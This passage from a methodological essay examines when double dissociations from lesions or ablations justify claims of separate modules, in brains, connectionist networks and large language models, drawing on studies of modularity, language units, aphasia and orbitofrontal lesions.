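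Sorting scores into "normal" and "impaired" does not solve the problem either. If the normal range begins at 90%, a score of 91% counts as normal and 89% as impaired, though the difference between them may be noise. Shallice's test requires a reliable difference between the two lesions on each task, and the two differences must be in opposite directions.

### What else could produce the table

Ruling out a single resource leaves many possibilities besides two separate systems. Chater imagines someone trying to infer how the digestive system is organized from allergies alone. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another has the reverse pattern. The same system digests both foods, and the difference may lie in some small chemical step. Similarly, two tasks could share nearly all their components and still dissociate completely if each also relies on one small component of its own.

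The scores in the table could arise even if neither task has a component of its own. Suppose that both tasks use components P and Q. Losing half of P lowers the score on task A by 60 points and on task B by 10, and losing half of Q lowers the score on A by 15 and on B by 50. If lesion 1 destroys half of P and lesion 2 destroys half of Q, the scores match the table exactly. Chater gives the example of a javelin thrower and a shot-putter with blisters on different parts of the hand. Each can still manage the other's event, although both events use the whole hand.

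In another of Chater's examples, people compensate for injuries. Someone who hurts their right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write legibly on a blackboard, while someone who hurts their legs can write on the board from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. Before the injuries, both tasks used the legs and the right hand, perhaps to the same degree. They dissociate because people can find a substitute for the right hand when picking fruit and for the legs when writing.

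Shallice himself described a double dissociation in a system without discrete components. One patient may be blind 15 degrees from the centre of gaze and see perfectly at 9 degrees, while another has the reverse pattern. The cells that respond at 9 and 15 degrees nevertheless belong to one continuous map. A language model's activation space is also continuous, so two directions that doubly dissociate could be two places in a similar map.

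### Double dissociations in artificial networks

Researchers have also produced double dissociations in networks whose structure they know. The best-known example concerns reading aloud. *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) describes two patients, PW and CAV. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones, so the two pass Shallice's test.

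Plaut and Shallice trained a network to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. Half were concrete and half abstract, in pairs such as TART and TACT that differ by one letter. The network represented meanings with 98 features, of which concrete words had 18.2 on average and abstract words 4.7. One set of connections produced a first approximation of a word's meaning from its spelling, and a loop of "clean-up" units then refined it. A concrete word's many features support one another, so the loop can repair a poor first approximation. Abstract words depend more on an accurate first approximation.

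Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined the effects of damaging this network. By Davies's account, removing 20% of the connections on the first pathway severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones, while removing 70% of the connections to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Yet every word uses both pathways. This is the same situation as with components P and Q, and someone who saw only the scores might well have inferred separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

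Malharin and colleagues asked whether the result would hold in a simpler network. Their network had one layer of units for spelling, one for meaning, and two sets of connections, one from spelling to meaning and one among the meaning units. They trained 10 networks on 80 words and made 10 copies of each, which gave them 100 simulated patients. They randomly removed 10% to 80% of the connections in one set and measured how far the output was from the correct meaning.

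Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually impaired performance on abstract words more than on concrete words, but at every level of damage some simulated patients were worse on concrete words. Random damage to the same connections could therefore produce either deficit. Damage to the connections among meaning units impaired performance on concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases.

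Malharin and colleagues call the first result a double dissociation, but they judged each deficit by comparing the two kinds of word within a single simulated patient. As the example of the mild and severe lesions shows, that comparison cannot rule out a single resource. Their averages across 100 patients are more informative because they show that the two sets of connections have different roles. We cannot infer those roles from two exceptional patients who had opposite deficits after damage to the first set.

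McClelland and Lupyan report a clearer cross-over in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. They trained a single network to form the past tense of regular and irregular English verbs, and it learned both perfectly. When they removed 80% of the connections before training, the network got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular ones right. When they instead kept the connections but left out the regular ending 60% of the time during training, to simulate trouble hearing it, the network got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones right. These scores pass Shallice's test, though one system handles both kinds of verb. McClelland and Lupyan interfered with learning, whereas an ablation acts on a model that has finished learning, so their result bears most directly on developmental disorders. They argue that the same caution applies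 to damage in adults.

### The reply from larger networks

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that many such demonstrations were artefacts of small networks. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, restates and extends the argument. Each unit adds up contributions from many others, some positive and some negative. In a small network, a single contribution can be larger than the total, and removing it makes the output swing unpredictably. Each unit then behaves almost like a module, and random damage can produce dissociations in any direction.

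In one of Bullinaria's tests, such oversized contributions were common with 30 hidden units (the units between input and output) and rare with 100. He found that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before these effects disappear. In networks that large, the apparent double dissociations became single ones, in which items that follow a common rule survived damage better than exceptions. This happened because training on each regular item also strengthens the other regular items.

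Bullinaria does not think Plaut's network contradicts this. The network's two pathways contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, so damaging one pathway has the opposite effect from damaging the other. The only disagreement is over whether to call the pathways modules, and he suggests that everyone might do better to avoid the word.

Bullinaria did, however, find an exception to the original claim. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and varied how often the irregular ones appeared in training. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular items, their frequency roughly made up for their irregularity. The network then lost mainly regular items under light damage and mainly irregular ones under heavy damage. He obtained a cross-over in a fully distributed network by choosing particular amounts of two kinds of damage,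 removing hidden units in one case and single connections in the other. This requires a delicate balance, but real language may contain one, because irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of use unless they are common.

The reassurance about large networks applies only partly to directional ablation. A modern language model is far bigger than any of these networks, and removing a few random connections should hardly affect it. But a direction chosen because a behaviour varies along it may have a large effect on which of two outputs the model produces. Its share of the total contribution can then be as large as that of a single unit in a small network.

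### Lesions that restore a lost ability

The table's arithmetic assumes that losing a resource never helps, but in brains it sometimes does. In the Sprague effect, damage to the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain impairs its vision. A second lesion, in the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure) on the opposite side, partly restores it (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016, *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*). A common explanation of such paradoxical effects is that the second lesion removes inhibition (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020, *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*).

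After the first lesion alone, a researcher would conclude that the damaged cortex was necessary for the lost ability. The partial recovery shows that the animal can regain some of that ability without that cortex. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) treat this as a general problem in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*. They simulated damage to a network modelled on the connections between the thalamus and the cortex, and found that every conventional inference from lesions, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. Double dissociation doesn't prevent this error because each half of it still comes from making one lesion at a time.

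In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found something similar in a small network that plays *Space Invaders*. Removing one neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, hardly changed the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself lowered it more than cutting any other connection. Removing either of two other neurons improved the score.

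Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore removed many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of the average difference an element makes across all combinations of the other elements. For example, suppose that lesions 1 and 2 together bring task A back up to 80%. The target of lesion 1 adds 60 points to task A when the other target is intact (100% against 40%), but only 5 when it is not (85% against 80%), so its Shapley value is the average, 32.5. The target of lesion 2 adds 15 points when the first target is intact and subtracts 40 when it is not, so its Shapley value is −12.5. The single lesions suggested that both targets help with task A, but on average the second one hinders it.

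### Dunn and Kirsner's stricter test

Even if no lesion improves anything, a single variable could produce the table's two lesion rows, provided that it helps one task and harms the other. For example, task A might be asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and task B answering directly when the request is clear. Both could depend on the model's readiness to ask. An ablation that lowers this readiness might leave A at 40% and B at 90%, and one that raises it might leave A at 85% and B at 50%.

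Dunn and Kirsner proposed a test in 1988 that excludes this explanation too. They looked for a reversed association, in which performance on two tasks rises together across some conditions and moves in opposite directions across others. This requires at least three conditions. If a single variable governs both tasks, and each task always responds to it in the same direction, then performance on one task must either never fall or never rise as performance on the other increases.

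The intact system can serve as the third condition. When the table's conditions are ordered by their scores for A (40%, 85%, 100%), the scores for B are 90%, 50% and 100%. B falls and then rises, so the association reverses. Cleaner results would have been weaker evidence. If lesion 1 had left B at 100% and lesion 2 had left A at 100%, a single variable, readiness, could have explained the scores. The intact model would be in the middle of its range, with too little readiness harming A and too much harming B.

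A reversed association shows that at least two things vary, but one of them may be uninteresting. Teuber suspected that any sizeable lesion has a specific effect that depends on its location and a general effect that depends on its size. In the clarifying-questions example, the ablations could produce the table by changing the model's readiness to ask and also making it slightly worse at everything. McClelland and Lupyan's verbs also meet the criterion. Versions of one network scored 38%, 75% and 100% on regular verbs and 97%, 22% and 100%, respectively, on irregular verbs.

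### Evidence without proof

Davies accepts that double dissociations do not logically imply separate modules, and denies that careful neuropsychologists ever assumed they do. In his account, neuropsychologists use inference to the best explanation, as other scientists do. Artificial networks have made this harder by adding credible alternative explanations. Researchers have to ask how much more likely a double dissociation is under one explanation than under another.

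Bayes' theorem expresses this precisely. Let T₁ be the theory that one system performs both tasks, T₂ the theory that there are two systems, and D the double dissociation:

P(T₂ | D) / P(T₁ | D) = [P(D | T₂) / P(D | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The last ratio is how much more plausible T₂ was beforehand. The middle ratio measures how much the double dissociation should change that judgement.

Davies estimates one of these quantities from an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow. They trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 separate lesions, each removing a random 1% of its connections. They counted a type of verb as spared if the network kept at least 95% of its original performance on that type, and as impaired if it kept at most half. Of these lesions, 126 spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one did the reverse. The chance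 that two lesions picked at random show these opposite patterns is 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million.

That low chance is not by itself strong evidence for two systems, because nobody had measured the corresponding chance for a network with two routes. If it were 13 in a million, the double dissociation would favour T₂ by a factor of 10. Someone who had thought T₁ 20 times as plausible as T₂ would still think it twice as plausible. Plunkett and Bandelow also point out that the count is lopsided, whereas one would expect two separate routes to produce the two kinds of dissociation more equally often.

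### Finding opposite pairs by searching

The figure of 1.3 in a million applies to a pair drawn at random. A researcher who searches all 13,720 lesions for opposite pairs will find 126, because the one unusual lesion pairs with each of the 126 lesions that show the opposite pattern. Neuropsychology has often worked more like this search, since researchers notice unusual patients and write about them. In 1991, Plaut and Shallice knew of only one patient, CAV, who read abstract words better than concrete ones.

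Thomas and de Wet (1999), in *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory*, measured how much selecting particular lesions matters. They compared a fully distributed network with a partly modular one, using two sets of training data about living and non-living things, and made 1,000 random lesions in each case. On average, a double dissociation appeared only when the network had modular structure and the two categories relied on its parts to different degrees. But they could find double dissociations in both networks, with both sets of data, by selecting rare lesions, so the selected results did not distinguish the architectures as the averages did.

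Language models make it easy to search for double dissociations. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* has 46 tasks, which form 1,035 pairs. Ablating 20 directions, which form 190 pairs, and testing each ablation on those tasks would give 196,650 possible double dissociations. Suppose all 20 ablations have the same effects, and a researcher accepts any difference with p below 0.05. If errors on the two tasks are independent, the chance that a given pair of directions and pair of tasks shows two significant differences with opposite signs is 0.05 × 0.05 / 2, or 0.00125. The search would therefore find about 246 double dissociations from noise alone.

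Retesting the selected pairs on new prompts would eliminate most of these, but not lesions like Plunkett and Bandelow's single exception, which presumably would harm regular verbs again on a second test. That lesion happened to damage connections that mattered more for regular verbs. Two arbitrary directions could just as reliably have different effects when ablated, without either having a particular function. To detect this, a researcher needs to know how often pairs of matched control directions produce opposite effects as large as those of the chosen pair.

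### Conditions for two directions

A convincing double dissociation of two directions first requires a cross-over, in which ablating direction 1 makes performance reliably worse on task A and reliably better on task B than ablating direction 2 does. The researcher should choose the directions and tasks before seeing the scores, or repeat the test on new prompts with newly estimated directions, and should report how many other combinations they tried. The two tasks must not be opposite sides of one choice, such as asking and answering. If they might be, the researcher needs a third condition that reverses the association and a reason to think general damage is not responsible.

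The result should also hold at more than one strength of ablation. A researcher can remove a fraction s of the component along r, between none and all of it:

h' = h − s(h·r)r

We can then plot each direction's scores as s rises from 0 to 1, with task A on one axis and task B on the other. If ablating either direction only reduces a shared resource, both series will lie on the same rising curve, apart from noise. If the directions contribute differently to the two tasks, the series will start at the intact model's scores and then diverge. A cross-over that appears at only one combination of strengths may depend on a delicate balance of the kind Bullinaria constructed.

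The researcher should also ablate both directions together. If ablating the second direction as well restores performance on task A, as in the Sprague effect, then A does not require what the first ablation removed.

Passing all these tests would support the claim that the two tasks depend on the two directions in different proportions. Claiming that each task uses only its own direction would also require an equivalence test showing that ablating the other direction lowers the task's score by less than a set limit. The results in the table would fail that test with a limit of 5 points, since lesion 2 lowers the score on task A by 15 points and lesion 1 lowers the score on task B by 10.

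## Dissociations found in language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 tasks against one another, rather than one chosen pair of abilities, in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight of the tasks concern language, such as choosing the verb that agrees with a subject. Twenty concern formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs). Nine concern physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float, and nine concern social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. In people, each of these domains relies mainly on a different network of brain regions, and Han and colleagues wanted to know whether language models are organized in the same way.

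Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues scored every neuron in the feed-forward blocks by taking the difference between its activations on the two prompts and multiplying it by the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's preference between the two answers responds to a small change in that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the prompts and also affects the answer. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the right answer, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

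They then ablated the neurons chosen for one task (the source) while the model worked on another (the target), by giving each neuron the activation it would have had on the target's alternative prompt. With 46 tasks there are 46 × 45 = 2,070 such pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. By domain, the average drops in percentage points were:

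| Domain | Its own neurons, its own tasks | Its own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average of 19.1. For social reasoning, neither comparison in the table was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146), so the ablations do not establish whether that domain has its own neurons.

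The result is clearest for language. Ablating language neurons lowered performance on language tasks by 20.4 points, while ablating the other domains' neurons lowered it by 0.4. Tasks in the other domains lost far more when their own neurons were ablated than when language neurons were. These results pass Shallice's test. The cross-domain effects are also well within a 5-point limit, though an average over hundreds of pairs could hide a few large effects.

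### What a full matrix adds to one pair

A full source-by-target matrix shows every pair of tasks, including those a researcher would not have picked out. It also separates specific effects from general ones. We can split the drop for source i and target j into four parts:

d_ij = m + s_i + t_j + e_ij

Here m is the average drop, s_i is how much damage ablating source i's neurons does in general, t_j is how fragile target j is in general, and e_ij is the remainder. Only the remainder is evidence of a particular link between the two tasks. Two sources and two targets give only one independent remainder, which a peculiarity of any one task could produce. With 46 tasks, a researcher can check whether the remainders are high throughout a domain.

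Han and colleagues compared the real domains with 10,000 random reassignments of tasks to domains, which almost never produced as large a difference (p < 0.0001). They were right to shuffle whole tasks, because the 2,070 cells come from only 46 tasks and so are not independent observations. They also left out the cases in which source and target are the same task. Neurons chosen for addition are bound to affect addition, but the selection doesn't guarantee that they affect logic.

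A positive interaction between source and target does not establish a double dissociation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ablated neurons selective for Chinese or for English in 17 models and measured the loss, which rises as next-token prediction gets worse. Ablating Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model. In 12 of the models, ablating English neurons did not reliably harm English more than Chinese. The interaction, which is the sum of these two differences in harm, was still positive in all 17.

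For example, suppose ablating Chinese neurons raises the loss by 3 units on Chinese and 1 on English, while ablating English neurons raises it by 0.5 on each. The interaction is (3 − 1) + (0.5 − 0.5) = 2. But the Chinese ablation does more harm to both languages, so damage to a single resource could explain all four increases. In the actual study, the asymmetry between the languages also reversed when the researchers ranked neurons by a different measure of importance.

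### How much the tasks need these neurons

Han and colleagues' main figures overstate how much each task depends on the ablated neurons, because the replacement values came from a prompt with a different answer. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, they repeated the experiment using each neuron's average activation instead. The within-domain drop shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Cross-domain drops shrank too, so the pattern remained. But the 1.8-point drop shows that the model hardly depends on these neurons' information for physical reasoning. Most of the original 14.9-point drop came from giving the model evidence for the wrong answer.

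The separation also depends on how many neurons are assigned to each task. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 0.05% of neurons in the same model, the within-domain drop was 12.9 times the cross-domain drop. When they ablated the top 5%, the ratio fell to 2.6, and ablating one domain's neurons lowered performance on the other domains' tasks by 16.6 points. The most important neurons for each domain are largely distinct, but many of the less important ones serve several domains.

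Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might be responding to topics. Han and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, where guessing would give 25%, because it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts. The tasks' top neurons overlapped 2.67 times as much within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2 small's ratio fell to 1.57. The prompts and method alone therefore do not produce the four groups. But GPT-2 small differs from a model hundreds of times its size in much more than reasoning ability, and it probably also distinguishes topics less finely.

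Comparing the prompts directly is a better control. When Han and colleagues grouped tasks by shared neurons, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were in meaning scored at most 0.39. This comparison doesn't control for similarities among the answers. The arithmetic tasks all end in a number, and Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer. Some "formal reasoning" neurons may therefore help the model write numbers but contribute little to calculating them.

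### Units chosen by their activity

Neuroscientists find a person's language regions with a localizer, which compares brain activity during sentences with activity during strings of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of stimuli on language models and selected the 1% of units that responded most reliably to sentences. A unit here is a single entry of the residual stream after a layer, and Llama-3-8B has 131,072 of them. Setting the selected units to zero severely impaired language in all ten models they lesioned. Mistral-7B, for example, continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it still completed the sentence correctly when the same number of random units were set to zero instead.

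These units clearly matter, but the experiment does not show that they matter for language in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without them cannot understand its input, and so cannot do any task given in words. In Han and colleagues' experiment, however, ablating the language neurons barely affected reasoning. The two studies mean different things by "language". AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units that distinguish English from gibberish, while Han and colleagues selected neurons that distinguish, for instance, "key" from "keys". A model can lose the distinction between "key" and "keys" and still follow an arithmetic problem.

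Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle raise a further objection in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). A few units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. If the localizer picked some of these, setting them to zero would disrupt the model whatever they represent. Random units would then be a poor control because, as with random directions, the ablations being compared would differ in size.

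AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other brain networks. They compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find units specialized for reasoning, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units specialized for social inference. They found reasoning units in only three models and social inference units in only four.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested these two localizers more thoroughly, on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. It set to zero the 1% of units with the highest activation, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%. Removing the high-activation units did not impair performance significantly more than removing the controls, and on one set of mathematics problems, removing the low-activation units impaired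 it most. Removing the units chosen by the arithmetic localizer also impaired reasoning about beliefs more than removing those chosen by the belief localizer. Comparing the belief units only with random ones would not have revealed this.

Residual stream entries can be negative, so the units with the lowest activations are not necessarily inactive. If the lowest 1% includes large negative values, setting them to zero changes the stream as much as zeroing positive values of the same magnitude.

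Han and colleagues may well have found separation where Jamaa and colleagues did not because the two studies used different selection methods. Model size cannot explain the difference, since four models appear in both studies. Han and colleagues took account of each neuron's effect on the answer and used hundreds or thousands of prompt pairs for each task, whereas the belief localizer uses ten stories of each kind and measures only activity. A localizer's failure to separate two abilities is therefore weak evidence that they depend on the same parts of the model.

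### Comparisons with aphasia

Researchers who compare damaged models with patients reach different conclusions, partly because they compare different things. Roll and colleagues used the same method to score 112,426 outputs from five lesioned models and 6,000 language samples from people with and without aphasia for symptoms of aphasia. Getting stuck in repetition occurred in 43.4% of the model outputs and 10.9% of the human samples, while word-finding trouble occurred in 0.3% and 22.2%. The symptoms also occurred in different combinations in models than in people.

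In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, then damaged the parts that had contributed most to the training. This damage caused more systematic, aphasia-like declines than the same amount of random damage. Their main measure was a single clinical score, which can fall for very different reasons, so it gives a looser comparison than a profile of separate symptoms would.

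Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, disturbed a vision-language model and recorded its mistakes in naming pictures. They used the mix of mistakes to predict where a patient who made them would have brain damage. In 67% of conditions, the prediction matched the damage in the five patients with the most similar mistakes more closely than expected by chance. But both the prediction and the choice of patients depend on the proportions of each type of mistake, so any system that made mistakes in humanlike proportions might pass this test.

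*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test by checking whether 88 patients and the same vision-language model failed on the same pictures, out of 175. For six of eight types of response, pictures that often drew that response from patients also tended to draw it from the model (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50). The exceptions were real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat", and nonsense words unlike the right one. Yang and colleagues had predicted both exceptions because the model does not process speech sounds. Some of the agreement may arise only because certain pictures are hard for anyone to name. Ablating directions for aphasia has not resolved this, because ablating random directions also undid most simulated lesions.

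### Directions for particular languages

In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) ablated pairs of directions for each of several languages in Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which has its own direction in the residual stream. For each language, they kept the features that were active in all 100 sample sentences, then discarded those that were just as consistently active on strings of random tokens, because many of these respond to things like punctuation. This usually left fewer than five features.

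Ablating the two strongest Portuguese features in a layer raised the loss on Portuguese and had a negligible effect on other languages. Ablating the German ones did the same for German. The texts came from a collection of parallel translations, so differences in subject matter are unlikely to explain these results. An earlier study, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found similar selectivity using features chosen by comparing several languages.

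These results have the form of a double dissociation between directions, but the way the features were selected partly guarantees it. The Portuguese features are almost inactive on German text. If German activations also have little component along the Portuguese directions, the ablation removes almost nothing from them, so performance on German will stay intact. This could happen even if the model processes Portuguese and German grammar in the same way.

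The loss on Portuguese could also rise merely because the model no longer represents which language it is writing. To test for this, a researcher could have the ablated model choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical Portuguese sentence. Since both are in Portuguese, identifying the language would not help it choose. If the model still chose correctly, the ablation would have removed a label for the language and left the grammar intact.

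English was an exception, since ablating its features barely changed the loss. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information specific to English with general concepts and spreads it over many features.

### Two stages of one process

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) used steering to test a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction could lead a model to classify harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's classification of the instruction. A model can also refuse an instruction that it internally classifies as harmless, so harmfulness and refusal are represented separately.

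The directions for harm and refusal may belong to one causal pathway. If a judgement of harm normally leads to a refusal, disrupting the judgement will also disrupt the refusal, while disrupting the refusal can leave the judgement intact. Two stages in such a series can be entirely distinct yet yield only a single dissociation. Steering also does not show how much an unsteered model relies on either direction.

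### Separate neurons and separate directions

We cannot infer from Han and colleagues' results how directional ablation would affect the same models. Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Suppose that one neuron is active only in arithmetic and another only in physical reasoning, but both write along the same direction. Deleting either neuron would impair only one ability, while ablating the direction would impair both.

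Two abilities can also have separate directions but depend on the same neurons. Suppose that neuron 1 writes along (1, 1) and neuron 2 along (1, −1). If their activations are n₁ and n₂, they add (n₁ + n₂, n₁ − n₂) to the stream. Later layers might use the first entry for arithmetic and the second for physical reasoning. The two abilities then have perpendicular directions, and ablating one direction spares the other ability. But each neuron contributes to both entries, so deleting either neuron disturbs both abilities. Saha and colleagues found this pattern in small recurrent networks, where removing subspaces produced a double dissociation but removing groups of neurons did not.

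AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment falls between the two approaches. Setting the jth entry of the residual stream to zero is the same as ablating the direction with 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. They therefore ablated directions, but only ones along the axes, and an ability could easily depend on a direction that combines hundreds of entries.

### A directional version of the 46-task matrix

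Repeating Han and colleagues' experiment with directions would require a direction for each task, and the usual difference of means will not provide one for many of their tasks. In one pair of sums the alternative answer is larger by 1, and in another it may be smaller by 2, so averaging over pairs mixes changes that have little in common. Even for subject-verb agreement, the differences largely cancel if half the pairs go from singular to plural and half from plural to singular. Han and colleagues' neuron scores avoid this problem because reversing the contrast also reverses the gradient, so the product of the two keeps its sign.

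The researcher could instead compare prompts that require the task with similar prompts that do not, but the resulting direction might represent the topic or the format rather than the task. The researcher could also collect the difference vectors from all the pairs and ablate the few directions along which they vary most. Ablating several directions would be a fairer comparison with the original experiment, which ablated more than a thousand neurons at a time.

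The directions would have to be stable across samples of prompts. Jalal-Kamali computed directions separately on two halves of the data. The two difference-of-means directions were similar, but the two fitted by a form of regression had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, even though they separated new requests about equally well. A matrix row based on such an unstable direction would reflect the sample of prompts more than the task.

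The directional version of Han and colleagues' ablation replaces the component along r with its value on the target's alternative prompt. The researcher should also run the matrix with the component's average value, to distinguish the effect of losing information from the effect of adding wrong information. They would also need to record how much each ablation changed the activations for every pair of source and target. If the arithmetic direction is nearly absent from social prompts, as the Portuguese features are from German text, then finding that social reasoning survives the ablation shows little about whether the two abilities share later steps.

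Ablations of different sizes can also have different kinds of effects. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that turning an activation mainly harms a model's general prediction of text, while changing its length by a comparable amount mainly harms syntax. Directional ablation both turns and shortens the activation. Removing a component one-tenth as long as the activation turns it by about 6 degrees and shortens it by 0.5%. In the earlier example, where h = (5, 0, 2), the ablation turned the activation by 34 degrees and shortened it by 17%. Two ablations of different sizes might therefore dissociate syntax from general prediction, regardless of what their directions represent.

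Every source direction therefore needs its own matched controls. With 20 controls for each of 46 directions, there would be 920 control ablations. Testing these and the 46 real ablations on every task would fill 966 × 46 = 44,436 cells for each model. A researcher who used one of Han and colleagues' six models could compare the resulting matrix directly with theirs. If two domains separated by neurons but not by directions, different parts of the model might be feeding the same signal, as with the two neurons that write along (1, 0).

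## Overlapping directions and fibres of passage

A lesion can have a large, repeatable effect and still be misleading, because it may also damage fibres of passage, which are nerve fibres that run through the tissue but serve other areas. For about four decades, damage to these fibres probably led researchers to credit one part of the monkey brain with abilities that depend on other parts.

That part is the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes. Monkeys did badly at reversal learning after surgeons removed it by suction. In this task, an animal learns that one of two objects hides food and must switch when the experimenter moves the food to the other. The monkeys also reacted abnormally to a fake snake. From such results, including those of a 1972 study by Jones and Mishkin, researchers concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex holds back outdated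 responses and regulates emotion.

In 2013, Rudebeck and colleagues compared two ways of lesioning the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys. Suction removes all the tissue, including fibres that pass through the area, whereas an injected toxin kills cell bodies and spares those fibres. According to Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, both groups of monkeys had the same training and lesions of similar extent. Suction impaired reversal learning, reactions to a snake and a third task, which tests whether a monkey that has eaten its fill of one food now prefers another. The toxin impaired only the third task, by about as much as suction did. Bell and Bultitude report that Rudebeck's team then used suction on a small part of the area, chosen to cut the passing fibres, and produced similar deficits in reversal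 learning and emotion.

Eldridge and colleagues looked for the severed fibres. They removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction on one side of the brain in three monkeys, then stained for an enzyme that marks the endings of fibres releasing acetylcholine. Staining was clearly weaker on the operated side in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in both of the impaired abilities. It did not differ between the two sides in the striatum, which gets most of its acetylcholine from its own cells. The study shows that suction damages these fibres, but not that this damage impairs reversal learning. The team did not test the monkeys' behaviour, because lesions on one side rarely have lasting effects on it.

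The revised account may not hold for every species or for the whole orbitofrontal cortex. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* reports that many studies of rodents and New World monkeys found temporary reversal deficits after fibre-sparing lesions. In rats, Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, found that the effect depended on whether the lesion was towards the front or the back of the area. *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* compared brain scans of nine macaques before and after they learned reversals. The changes were prominent at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex and in the neighbouring insula, outside the central region that most of the debate concerns.

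A matched control would not have exposed the original error. Removing an equally large piece of cortex elsewhere by suction would have cut different fibres, so the deficit would still have looked specific to the orbitofrontal cortex. Ablating a random direction in a language model has the same limitation as a control. Even if it removes as much as ablating the direction under study, the random direction will not overlap with the same other directions.

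### What else lies along a direction

A later component of the model that reads the residual stream linearly does so with some vector w, and receives h·w. After the ablation of r, it receives

h'·w = h·w − (h·r)(w·r)

so the immediate change in the readout is −(h·r)(w·r). In the earlier example, h = (5, 0, 2), r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h·r = 3. Suppose that a component reads only the second entry, with w = (0, 1, 0). Before the ablation it receives 0. Since w·r = 0.8, it afterwards receives −3 × 0.8 = −2.4. A cut fibre falls silent, but here a silent readout has begun to carry a signal.

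The change is zero if the activation has no component along r, or if w is perpendicular to r. So the overlap between r and w (their cosine similarity when both have length one) isn't enough to predict a side effect.

Some overlap is unavoidable if a model represents more features than its stream has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The stream in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so it can hold at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for that model. The Welch bound, a mathematical result the paper cites, implies that the typical cosine similarity between two of these features is at least 0.02, however training arranges them.

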